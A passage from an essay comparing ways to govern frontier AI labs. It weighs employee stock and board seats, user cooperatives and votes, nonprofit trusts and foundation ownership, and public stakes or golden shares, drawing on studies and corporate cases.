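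This is fairly good evidence that a minority of employee directors would not scare away a lab's investors, but much weaker evidence that they would make the lab safer. Most of the companies were small, with fewer than 7% of those founded after the reform reaching 500 employees, and the study measured wages and investment, not harm to outsiders. More investment would not necessarily make a lab more cautious, since the money might simply go to chips.

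### Votes that follow the share price

Lab employees receive much of their pay in stock, so they are already investors. Stock compensation at OpenAI averages around $1.5 million per employee, according to Blockport's *600+ OpenAI employees sell shares as valuation hits $852B*. OpenAI and Anthropic arranged for employees to sell some of their stock to outside investors while the companies were still private.

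| Share sale | Size | Company's valuation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Up to $2 billion | $157 billion | Up to $10 million per person |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | Up to $30 million per person, after two years at the company |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $5–6 billion planned | $350 billion | Open after one year at the company |

The proceeds were split very unevenly. More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's 2025 sale, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. Those 75 received about a third of the money.

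The earlier example of a risky release, in which the lab had a 99% chance of a 2% gain in value and a 1% chance of ruin, shows how stock can change an employee's interests. An employee with $40 million of the lab's stock would gain $800,000 if the release went well and lose the whole stake if it didn't, so on average she would gain $392,000:

0.99 × $800,000 − 0.01 × $40,000,000 = $392,000

An employee with stock who cared only about money should vote for the release. She should vote against it only if preventing the accident were worth more than $39.2 million to her, nearly her entire stake. A colleague with a salary and no stock would gain little from the release and could lose his job in an accident, so he should oppose it. Employees without stock therefore have good reason to be careful, but paying them in stock gives them the same interests as investors.

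Wealth might also make employees more independent. Someone with $40 million may not care much about another $800,000, and some employees plan to give most of their money away. But donors also want a high share price, because it lets them give more. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, their fortunes depend on one company. Those who later sell and put the money elsewhere will have less reason to vote with investors.

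A company can also use stock to discourage employees from leaving or falling out with it. Fortune (2024) reported that in the 2024 sale, OpenAI guaranteed former employees the chance to sell only $2 million of stock if too many people wanted to sell. When OpenAI's staff revolted in November 2023 to bring Altman back, his dismissal had put another sale of their shares in doubt, according to The Information.

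Employees can have votes without a claim on earnings, as with Anthropic's new Class E shares. These shares give employees votes on a few matters, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks employees and founders together can overrule the company's trust. Employees who hold Class E shares may still vote with their ordinary stock in mind.

### What staff campaigns have achieved

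Some employees have acted on principle at risk to their own wealth. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing stock that made up most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from them.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. California law has required part of what they asked for since January 2026. It bars frontier developers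 from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel.

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control, and said it had decided after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees may have contributed to the decision, but the attorneys general had the legal power to obstruct the plan.

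Employee campaigns against military work have achieved less in recent years. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google did not end them, and in February 2025 it withdrew its promise about weapons.

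A year later, hundreds of employees, most at Google and the rest at OpenAI, urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, then added wording against domestic surveillance after public criticism.

In these cases, employees got the most when a concession required little of the company or when officials could compel it to act. They got little when the company risked losing a large customer. If staff had voted, the signers at Google DeepMind would have needed about ten times as many supporters to win. But some colleagues who agreed with them may have been afraid to sign, and a secret ballot would have protected those people.

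### Four ways to give employees a say

| Arrangement | What employees could do | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Choose the whole board | Most of them usually put safety above the value of their stock |
| A third of board seats | See confidential papers, argue and vote | They elect directors who raise dangers, even when this costs them money |
| A veto on named decisions | Block a release, for example | Enough of them to reach the threshold would give up the gain |
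| Protected channels for dissent | Warn the board, a regulator or the public | At least one who knows of the danger will report it |

Full ownership requires the most of employees, and the lab would still have trouble raising capital and reaching agreement. When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it let employees have more control without full ownership by giving their shares ten votes each. The Collective Intelligence Project cites Ginkgo as a model, but warns that employees can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite stands to earn large sums.

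The case for giving employees board seats depends less on their motives, because employee directors could be useful even if they were outvoted. A director who learns from colleagues that a safety test was cut short can tell the rest of the board, and investors' directors may not want to be on record as having ignored it.

An employee veto on releases could stop a dangerous model but couldn't force a release, so employees who cared only about their stock would never use it. The share of staff needed for a veto is hard to set. If it takes half the staff to block a release, the veto will probably fail whenever a lot of money is at stake. If it takes 5%, a small group could block safe models to bargain for higher pay. A lab could reduce that risk by letting the small group only delay a release, say for 30 days, while outsiders examined the model.

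Protected channels for reporting dangers need the fewest assumptions. They can work even if nearly everyone at the lab cares mainly about the share price, because one person with evidence is enough. That person's motives matter little if someone else can check the evidence. The California law helps, but it covers only employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance might not qualify.

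An employee's warning also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An employee who thought that decision was wrong would need to reach the nonprofit's safety committee, which can halt the release.

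## The case for users

Users see far less of what happens inside a lab than its employees do. Someone who asks a model about a medical symptom or a lease often can't tell whether the answer is right, or whether the lab changed the model last week to make it cheaper to run. A company that has built its products on one lab's model may accept a price rise because switching would cost more. Users also help to make the product, since labs can learn from their conversations and ratings, but they get no vote in the lab's decisions in return.

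Customers have sometimes dealt with problems like these by owning the firm. An investor-owned life insurer could gamble with its customers' premiums. According to Hansmann, only mutual companies, which their policyholders own, managed to sell whole-life policies until American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century. Most AI users are less exposed than those policyholders, because they pay monthly or not at all and can stop when they like.

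### How farmers came to own power companies

The closest match to a locked-in user is probably a farmer who needed electricity in the early 1930s. About 90% of urban areas in the United States had reliable power then, compared with about 10% of rural ones. Private utilities thought farms were too scattered to repay the cost of the lines. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) reports that farmers had formed roughly fifty electricity cooperatives by then. Many failed because of poor management, technical faults or hostility from the utilities that sold them power.

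From 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration, a new federal agency, gave cooperatives cheap loans to build lines and helped to organise and run the cooperatives. Congress provided $410 million over ten years (Smith, 2026, *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*). Each member had one vote, however much electricity they used, and a claim to a share of any surplus. Within three years, 417 cooperatives were serving about 288,000 households. The share of farms without electricity fell from 96.8% in 1925 to 10% in 1950.

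Hansmann's theory explains much of this success. One local network can serve an area more cheaply than two, so customers of an investor-owned network would have needed a regulator to protect them from high prices. The members also wanted much the same thing from their cooperative, which made shared ownership easier. But Jeter and colleagues argue that the government chose cooperatives because private utilities refused the job, not because cooperatives were necessarily the most efficient form.

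Ownership gave the farmers little control. Jeter and colleagues describe boards that in effect appointed themselves, officers who hired their relatives, and directors who did business with their own cooperative. Members had very little to gain from studying the accounts. Because nobody could hold more than one vote, no large owner emerged with a reason to supervise the managers, and no outsider could buy enough votes to replace them.

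The problem persists. Cooperatives now serve 42 million people. Smith cites a 2016 study that found turnout was consistently below 10% in more than 70% of their elections. If too few members attend a meeting for a valid vote, the sitting directors typically stay on. Smith argues that many boards keep turnout low on purpose, and that their lack of accountability helps explain why cooperatives rely too heavily on expensive coal.

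### Whether users could own a lab

A lab's users have much less in common than the farmers, who lived near one another and bought the same product. A bank that runs its customer service on a model wants the model to behave predictably and wants long notice before the lab retires it. A developer who sells an app built on the model wants low prices and some assurance that the lab won't launch a competing app. Someone who chats for free wants the service to stay free, which the bank and the developer would have to help pay for.

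Business customers would make the most plausible owners. They are fewer than individual consumers, and a large one spends enough on AI to justify the effort of supervising the lab. Hansmann's *Ownership of the firm* describes wholesale and supply cooperatives owned by businesses as quite common in the United States, and consumer retail cooperatives as relatively rare. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the Associated Press, a news cooperative that local newspapers formed in the nineteenth century.

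The invented numbers from the worked example show how much this could matter. Dealing with the lab by contract cost users 5 in total, and owning it would have cost them 12. Suppose business customers bear 3 of that 5 and could own the lab at a cost of 7. They would become the efficient owners once their contracting cost passed 13, whereas the contracting cost of all users had to pass 18 before users as a whole did. But business owners might well raise consumers' prices or end the free service. If consumers lost enough, business ownership would no longer be efficient.

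Raising capital is a harder problem for a user-owned lab. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion would come to $900 each if split among a billion users, with about $70 of that due within a year, and many AI users now pay nothing. The lab would probably have to borrow most of its money, as the farmers did, but their lender was a government agency that wanted cooperatives to succeed.

Lock-in is also weak at present, at least for consumers, who can open a rival's chatbot in a minute. Software developers can often send the same request to another lab's model, though they then have to retest their product. Brokers had less reason to own stock exchanges once they could trade elsewhere, and users similarly have less reason to own a lab while several sell similar models. Switching helps much less with hidden quality, because users who can't judge one lab's answers may not be able to judge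 a rival's either.

The case for user ownership would be stronger if one lab pulled so far ahead that its rivals were no longer real substitutes. It would also be stronger if customers found it hard to move their AI agents, which carry out long tasks using customers' files and accounts, to another lab. A company might spend two years teaching an agent how it handles suppliers, and then find that the agent's memory and tools work only with one lab's models. Even then, it might be easier to regulate prices, or to require labs to let customers take an agent's memory elsewhere, than to organise millions of owners.

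### Facebook's votes

Facebook tried giving its users a vote without making them owners. After an outcry over new terms of use, Facebook (2009) promised that users could comment on policy changes and, if enough of them did, vote on the changes. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. The process did not cover decisions about products.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
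|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 74% for the new policies | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |

Facebook followed only the first of its three user votes, the one that agreed with it. That vote would have needed about 60 million participants to be binding, but Facebook said it would accept the result anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It then adopted the policies that voters had approved, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reports. When voters rejected a change in June 2012, the company pointed to the threshold and called the vote advisory (its statement appears in the Benton Institute's *Results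 of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*). It did the same in December.

The December changes also abolished user votes. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the system had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality". Facebook had promoted the vote through emails and news feeds, according to *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012). Facebook had a billion users, so about 300 million would have had to vote to bind the company, nearly 450 times as many as did.

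A lower threshold might not have been much better. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook talked of lowering it in 2009. It was still 30% in 2012. If a turnout of 0.05% of a billion users had been enough, a majority of about 250,000 people could have decided for everyone. A rival company or a government could probably find that many supporters or create that many fake accounts.

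### Directors and assemblies

Users could also elect one or two directors, much as employees do in Germany. Deciding who may vote would be difficult. Many electricity cooperatives allow one vote per meter, so four people who share a meter get one vote between them. A lab would have to decide whether a bank with 50,000 staff on one account gets one vote or 50,000, and whether free accounts get any.

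An assembly chosen by lottery would avoid the turnout problem. In a random sample of 1,000 users, the share who favour a proposal will usually be within about three percentage points of the share among all users. Such a sample would have been a better guide to what Facebook's users wanted than the votes of 668,872 volunteers. The lab could also pay assembly members to study a question for several days, while voters in a mass election have little reason to do so. However, people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline, and whoever writes the questions and chooses the expert witnesses has a lot of influence over the answers.

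The Collective Intelligence Project suggests several bodies of this kind. A stakeholder council, with a changing membership of experts and members of the public, could hold a seat on the lab's board or have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Its decisions could be binding or advisory. Evaluation juries of experts would rate how serious a model's social harms are. The only proposal that always includes blocking power is the golden share, a special share that would let an outside organisation block certain violations of the lab's mission.

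Users could instead try to control the data they supply. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes data cooperatives, which put pooled data under their members' ownership, much as a credit union does with savings. A large cooperative could refuse to license its data to a lab that treated users badly. But it would lose its bargaining power if the lab could get similar data from nonmembers, and owning data would not give its members the computing power to train a rival model.

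### What the labs have tried

Labs have consulted the public about how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project with 1,002 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements, such as rules about what a chatbot should refuse to do, and cast 38,252 votes.

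The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. They sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. This protects the smaller group. If 95% of a large group but only 30% of a small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, even though a large majority of all participants may agree with it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles.

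Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, though the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles. They also removed some proposals that their training method couldn't carry out, including one that the AI should report illegal activity.

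For *Collective alignment* (2025), a more international study, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

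OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, they adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, and OpenAI did not report how the adopted changes affected a trained model.

Neither experiment gave anyone a binding right. Both also concerned how a model should answer. That matters to users, but it is a small part of what a lab's controllers decide, and nobody asked the participants whether to release a model or sell the company.

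### People who are not users

A lab that faithfully served its users could still treat other people badly. A landlord who screens tenants with a model is a user, but the tenants may not be. Scammers would want a model that refused fewer requests, and many honest users might vote for one too because refusals annoy them, while the people who received the scam messages would have no vote.

Public consultations can miss these people as well. Huang and colleagues sampled American adults instead of Anthropic's customers, but they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. OpenAI required its participants to be able to read English.

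An assembly drawn by lottery from the whole population could include the tenants and the scammer's targets, which an election among account holders could not do reliably. But people who neither pay a lab nor work for it have little to withhold if the lab ignores them. Unless the state acted on their behalf, they would depend on the powers the lab's charter gave the assembly and on whoever could amend that charter.

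## The case for a nonprofit or a trust

Most of the people a lab could harm have no contract with it or vote in its decisions. Trustees could act for them by controlling the lab for a stated purpose and taking none of its profits. Such arrangements are much older than AI. Nonprofits run most American hospitals, and foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the drug company Novo Nordisk.

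### Why firms without owners exist

Sometimes the people most exposed to a firm cannot practically own it. Hansmann gives the example of donors who pay Oxfam to feed famine victims in Africa. They never see the food, so a charity with owners could keep the money and deliver very little. Donors would expect this and stop giving. They are too scattered to supervise the charity as its owners, and many give only once. The remaining solution is a nonprofit, which has no owners. Its managers may not pocket the surplus, so they have much less to gain by cheating donors.

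The same reasoning applies to buyers who cannot judge quality. A nursing home can save money by sedating its residents so they need less care, and their families may never find out.

The ban on distributing profit also removes the managers' usual reason to work hard. Hansmann's best explanation for why they do so anyway is that they take pride in the job and identify with the organisation's goals. These incentives are weak, but managers at a nonprofit have no prospect of getting rich that might outweigh them.

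The invented numbers from the worked example can illustrate when a nonprofit is worth its costs. Once users' contracting cost had risen to 20, investor ownership cost 27 in total and user ownership 25. Suppose a nonprofit cuts the users' cost to 4, while investors and employees still lose 9 and 4 from dealing with the lab by contract. If its unsupervised managers waste 6, the total is 6 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 23, which is lower than under either form of ownership, so the lab should have no owners. If they waste more than 8, user ownership is cheaper again.

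### From famine relief to AI safety

A lab's safety work, like a food delivery in a distant country, is hard to check. If a lab says it tested a model thoroughly, outsiders can't easily tell what it left out. They have more reason to believe it if the people who control the lab gain nothing from rushing the release.

Donors can stop giving to a charity they distrust, but humanity has no payments to withhold from an AI lab. The lab's customers pay mostly for a model that works well for them. A bank, for example, won't pay much extra for a model that is less likely to help somebody attack a third party. So although a nonprofit nursing home may attract families because they trust it, a nonprofit lab would get little commercial reward for protecting strangers.

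A lab also needs far more capital than donors can supply, so a nonprofit usually controls a company with outside investors. The ban on distributing profit applies to the nonprofit but not to the company, so the executives and engineers who decide how long to test a model may still own stock and get richer if the model is released sooner.

Trustees who earn nothing from the lab may still favor releasing a model too early, because they want the lab to beat its rivals or believe that a quick release is best for the world.

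### Purpose in place of shareholders

Hansmann's explanation doesn't fit every business that a nonprofit controls. A charitable trust controls Hershey, even though anyone can judge the quality of a chocolate bar. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that such firms do well because a shared purpose can fill much of the role that shareholders fill elsewhere.

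A purpose other than profit can help managers settle trade-offs, as when the clothing company Patagonia expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that it would sell fewer new clothes. It can also motivate employees, who may work harder or accept lower pay if they know that the gains won't go to shareholders. And it can give employees a standard for judging their managers, so they can protest when managers abandon it.

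Their largest piece of evidence is a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found better accounting results and stock returns where the firm's purpose was clear. They also cite a field experiment in which call-centre fundraisers did significantly better when they had a higher purpose in mind.

These studies are reasonable evidence that purpose can motivate people, but weak evidence that it can replace shareholders. Firms with stock returns have shareholders, so the large study mostly shows that purpose may help firms that already have them. Success may also make it easier for employees to believe in a firm's purpose. Neither study measured whether purposeful firms did less harm to outsiders.

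Hwang and Lund cite the 2023 revolt by OpenAI's staff, which they regard as a check on a misguided board, as evidence that employees enforce an organization's purpose. But the staff also had a lucrative share sale at stake, so it is hard to tell how much of the revolt was about the mission.

Labs also fit the theory less well than they first appear to. Hwang and Lund expect nonprofit control of a company with investors to work well when the company has high margins and large capital needs, and they name OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. But they also warn that paying managers in stock can weaken the motivation that comes from purpose, and labs pay their staff very heavily in stock. They say a purpose must be specific to be useful, but "the benefit of humanity" can justify either delaying a model or hurrying it. They also rely on competition to keep managers efficient when shareholders can't,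 but competition is one of the main pressures that a lab's trustees are supposed to resist.

### Trustees with nothing at stake

The main objection to trustees is that nobody can hold them to account. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, so no electorate can remove them and no investor can buy control. Trustees who make a costly mistake lose none of their own money. State attorneys general are supposed to supervise charities, but Hwang and Lund report that these officials generally lack the resources and incentives to do it carefully.

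An attorney general who does step in may not be acting for the people the charity serves. The trust that controls Hershey exists mainly to fund a school for low-income children. In 2002 its trustees considered selling their stake in the company to make the school's finances safer, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, a 42% premium for shareholders. Residents of the company's home town feared job losses. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block the sale, a judge temporarily halted it, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars Klick and Sitkoff, whom Hwang and Lund cite, argue that blocking the sale left both shareholders and society worse off.

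The reply is that trustees are useful because they have no money at stake. In the earlier example of a risky release, the lab's owners had a financial reason to ignore $15 billion in expected losses to victims. A trustee without stock would not profit from the release and could take those losses into account.

I think this reply is right about the trustees' motives, but it doesn't show that they will decide well. Trustees get little credit when a good model comes out on time and a lot of blame if a model they approved causes a disaster, so they might block models that would save many lives. They might also defer to the chief executive, who knows far more than they do and is easier to agree with than to fight. Removing their financial interest removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make them knowledgeable or diligent.

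### What foundation-owned companies show

Northern Europe has decades of evidence on whether such boards neglect their companies. Its enterprise foundations are nonprofits that own or control ordinary businesses, often because a founder gave them the shares. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) find it striking that so many successful companies have long been under the complete control of self-appointing boards. Hwang and Lund cite figures showing that about 1,400 of these foundations in Denmark account for more than 70% of the stock market's value and roughly half of the country's research and development. Novo Nordisk alone makes up a large part of both. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since the nineteenth century and spends its dividends on basic research.

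In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, excluding banks and utilities. Foundations controlled 97 of them. The study matched each of these 97 with family-owned or investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industry.

| Average | Foundation-owned | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 12.1% | 10.0% |
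| Market value relative to assets | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Age of firm | 68 years | 51 years |

Foundation-owned firms still earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets after adjustment for age, debt, growth and other differences. Their annual spending on buildings and equipment was also higher by about 1.1% of assets, compared with the average firm's total of 7.6%. Stock markets reacted slightly better to their acquisitions, where managers without demanding owners might be expected to waste money.

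Thomsen has also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. American nonprofit hospitals also close less often than for-profit ones, at roughly 0.2% a year compared with about 0.9%, according to a study that Hwang and Lund cite. However, long survival is weaker evidence of good management at a nonprofit than at other firms. Hansmann points out that nonprofit savings banks lasted long after deposit insurance had removed the reason for them, because nobody stood to gain by closing or selling them. Similarly, foundations could be keeping managers longer out of patience or out of neglect.

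The higher profits may also have causes other than foundation ownership, since founders are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could foresee success that far ahead. They also found that foundation ownership was more strongly linked to performance where the foundation had taken over more than 45 years earlier, and had no clear link to return on assets where it had taken over more recently.

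But survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. A company ruined by its foundation in the 1970s could not appear in a sample that starts in 2001, so the older group contains only companies that survived. The authors don't claim to have shown that foundation ownership causes better performance. Several enterprise foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, paid for the research.

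Results are worse in some other samples. In Germany, foundation-owned firms have performed slightly worse financially than similar companies. Hwang and Lund mention 17 savings associations that became stock companies under foundation ownership after 1988, of which only six survived to 2009. They describe these conversions as forced, so no founder had picked the best candidates for foundation ownership. But banks with ordinary owners also did very badly in 2009.

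Together, these studies are good evidence that a company without profit-seeking owners can be well run, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a particular lab changed owners.

### Making money and turning it down

The European record is also a limited guide to AI. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. Some nonprofits want income for their charitable work, and their companies pursue profit much as competitors do. Eldar and Ørberg put Novo Nordisk, Rolex and IKEA in this group. Other nonprofits want the company itself to serve a social purpose, even when that reduces its profits. OpenAI was an example before its restructuring in 2025.

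The good financial results come largely from companies run for income, but the argument for putting trustees in charge of a lab depends on the trustees turning income down. Thomsen explains that a Danish foundation's founding purpose often includes the company's long-term development as well as charitable grants. Trustees with that purpose have little reason to restrain the company.

The closest evidence on how foundation-owned companies treat outsiders is their scores for environmental, social and governance performance. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which these companies scored about 8 percentage points higher than others. This suggests that their owners may care somewhat more about outsiders. But the scores cover matters like pollution and working conditions, and a company can do well on them without ever giving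 up a major product.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a foundation can act forcefully. It holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes through a holding company. The company's share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. The company's board wanted to add a few members and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much bigger change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. The next month shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board. He had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

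Scattered stockholders would have struggled to replace a board that quickly. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that foundations leave managers alone, at least when the company's share price and market share are falling. Much of the foundation's wealth was in Novo Nordisk stock, so it had a strong financial reason to act, even though its trustees did not own that wealth. An AI lab's trustees would have to be just as forceful when sales were booming and the danger was still hypothetical.

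The change also put the same person in charge of both boards. Hansmann suggests that foundation-owned companies may do well partly because a separate foundation board judges the company from outside. That is harder when the foundation's chair also leads the company's board. Although the other shareholders owned 72% of Novo Nordisk, they had only 23% of the votes and could not have stopped the change.

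### Three designs

A founder who wants trustees to protect a lab's mission can give them voting shares, votes without equity, or only a veto over certain decisions.

| | Nonprofit with equity | Trust with votes only | Trust with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually picks the trustees | The existing board | The founders at first, then the trustees | Whoever the charter or contract names |
| Who can sue them | Mainly the state attorney general | The attorney general if the trust is charitable, otherwise mostly an enforcer named in its founding document | Mainly the other parties to the contract |
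| What information they are owed | A stockholder's right to inspect records, plus what the directors they elect can share | A stockholder's right to inspect records, plus anything the charter adds | Only what the charter or contract promises |

**Equity** gives a nonprofit its own money, so it can hire experts and lawyers without asking the lab to pay for them. It also gives the nonprofit a reason to want the lab to make a profit. A nonprofit that owned 26% of the lab in the risky-release example, the share that OpenAI's nonprofit parent held after the restructuring, would expect about $1.3 billion of the owners' $4.9 billion gain. The trustees couldn't keep this money, but they could spend it on causes they cared about.

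American tax law makes this design awkward. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one donor or a small group, generally may not own more than 20% of a business. If it doesn't sell the excess in time, it faces a tax of up to 200%, according to Eldar and Ørberg. Other nonprofits face few such limits. The law also offers little protection against pressure from a company's outside investors. Jones writes in *Enterprise Foundations* that attorneys general could in theory force OpenAI's nonprofit to put public benefit above profit. To do so, they would have to notice the problem and be willing to fight a very rich company.

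A nonprofit that holds **votes without equity** has no financial interest in releasing a model. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes, while a separate trust has about 93% of the votes and almost no equity. Similarly, a trust controls Patagonia, while a nonprofit receives the company's profits and spends them on environmental causes. Anthropic's trust follows the same design.

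Trustees of this kind depend on others for money and information. A lab that pays for their staff can keep that staff small. The right to inspect records helps trustees investigate a past decision, but the process is slow and they have to know what to ask for. Trustees can also be hard to sue. Since 2008 Delaware has allowed trusts that have a noncharitable purpose and no identifiable beneficiary. There is then no beneficiary to complain, so if the founder names a friend as enforcer, the trust may have no real supervision.

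**A veto** takes the least power from investors, which should make it the easiest design to finance. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it took over finance and operations but left an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. That board chose its own successors and later sued Unilever over a decision it opposed. A lab's trustees could have only the power to veto releases, a sale of the company and changes to its purpose.

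Overseers with only a veto could block a reckless release but couldn't dismiss the executive who kept proposing one. They also couldn't stop a lab from gradually moving researchers from safety to product work, because no single decision would come to them for approval.

In all three designs, trustees who pick their own successors may come to resemble one another. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, offers an alternative. A foundation owns it, and a council of 45 people chooses the foundation's board. Seven Norwegian organisations, including associations of shipowners and marine insurers, appoint 19 members of the council. Employees have seven seats, and the council elects the other 19 members. A lab could give such seats to scientific academies, consumer groups and public health bodies. But outside organisations fill fewer than half the seats at Det Norske Veritas.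 They also represent industries that lose money when ships sink, and a lab would find it harder to identify organisations that would suffer most from an AI disaster and also understand the technology.

Eldar and Ørberg think reformers should worry more about trustees' ties to investors than about their ties to founders and donors. At a lab, founders are often investors too, because they own a lot of stock. A rule that kept out anyone with a financial interest in the lab, its suppliers or its rivals would exclude many of the people who know most about AI. The trustees would then need their own technical staff, with access to the lab's models.

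Denmark relies partly on the character of its trustees, but foundation law, government supervision and capital markets also play a part, as Thomsen (2018) describes in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*. An American lab that copied only the self-appointing board would leave out much of that system.

A lab's founders can use its charter to set when trustees receive information. Trustees who see the safety test results the night before a launch can do little except trust the executives who sent them. The charter could bar a release until the trustees have had the full results for 30 days, so executives who sent them late would only delay their own launch.

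## The case for public bodies

People can vote out a government that fails to protect them, which gives governments an advantage over trustees. Tenants whose landlords screen them with an AI model, and targets of AI-written scams, are usually citizens of a state that can tax, regulate or buy the lab. But this advantage is limited to a country's own voters, and most of the people an American lab could harm can't vote in US elections.

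The other argument for public control is based on how powerful the technology may become. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. No country lets private shareholders decide who may have a nuclear weapon. If models become nearly as dangerous, or come to do much of the economy's work, it is hard to see why a founder with extra voting rights should decide who gets access to them.

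Both arguments support some kind of public power over labs, but a government can have a lot of power over a lab without owning any of it.

### Five kinds of public control

A state that owned a lab outright would appoint its board, pay for its chips and keep its profits. Few politicians propose this. Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest, with a plan for the public to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and hold the stock in a public wealth fund, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. If the shares carried votes, the government could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need one more share to pass anything without other shareholders' support.

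A **minority stake** for the public has support from people who agree on little else. Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, but less than half. President Trump has talked of a "partnership with the American public", and his administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a government fund, but Anthropic is not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits.

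A **special share**, or golden share, could let a government veto named decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project wants an outside organisation to have a similar veto. The Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The administration can use it to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, for example.

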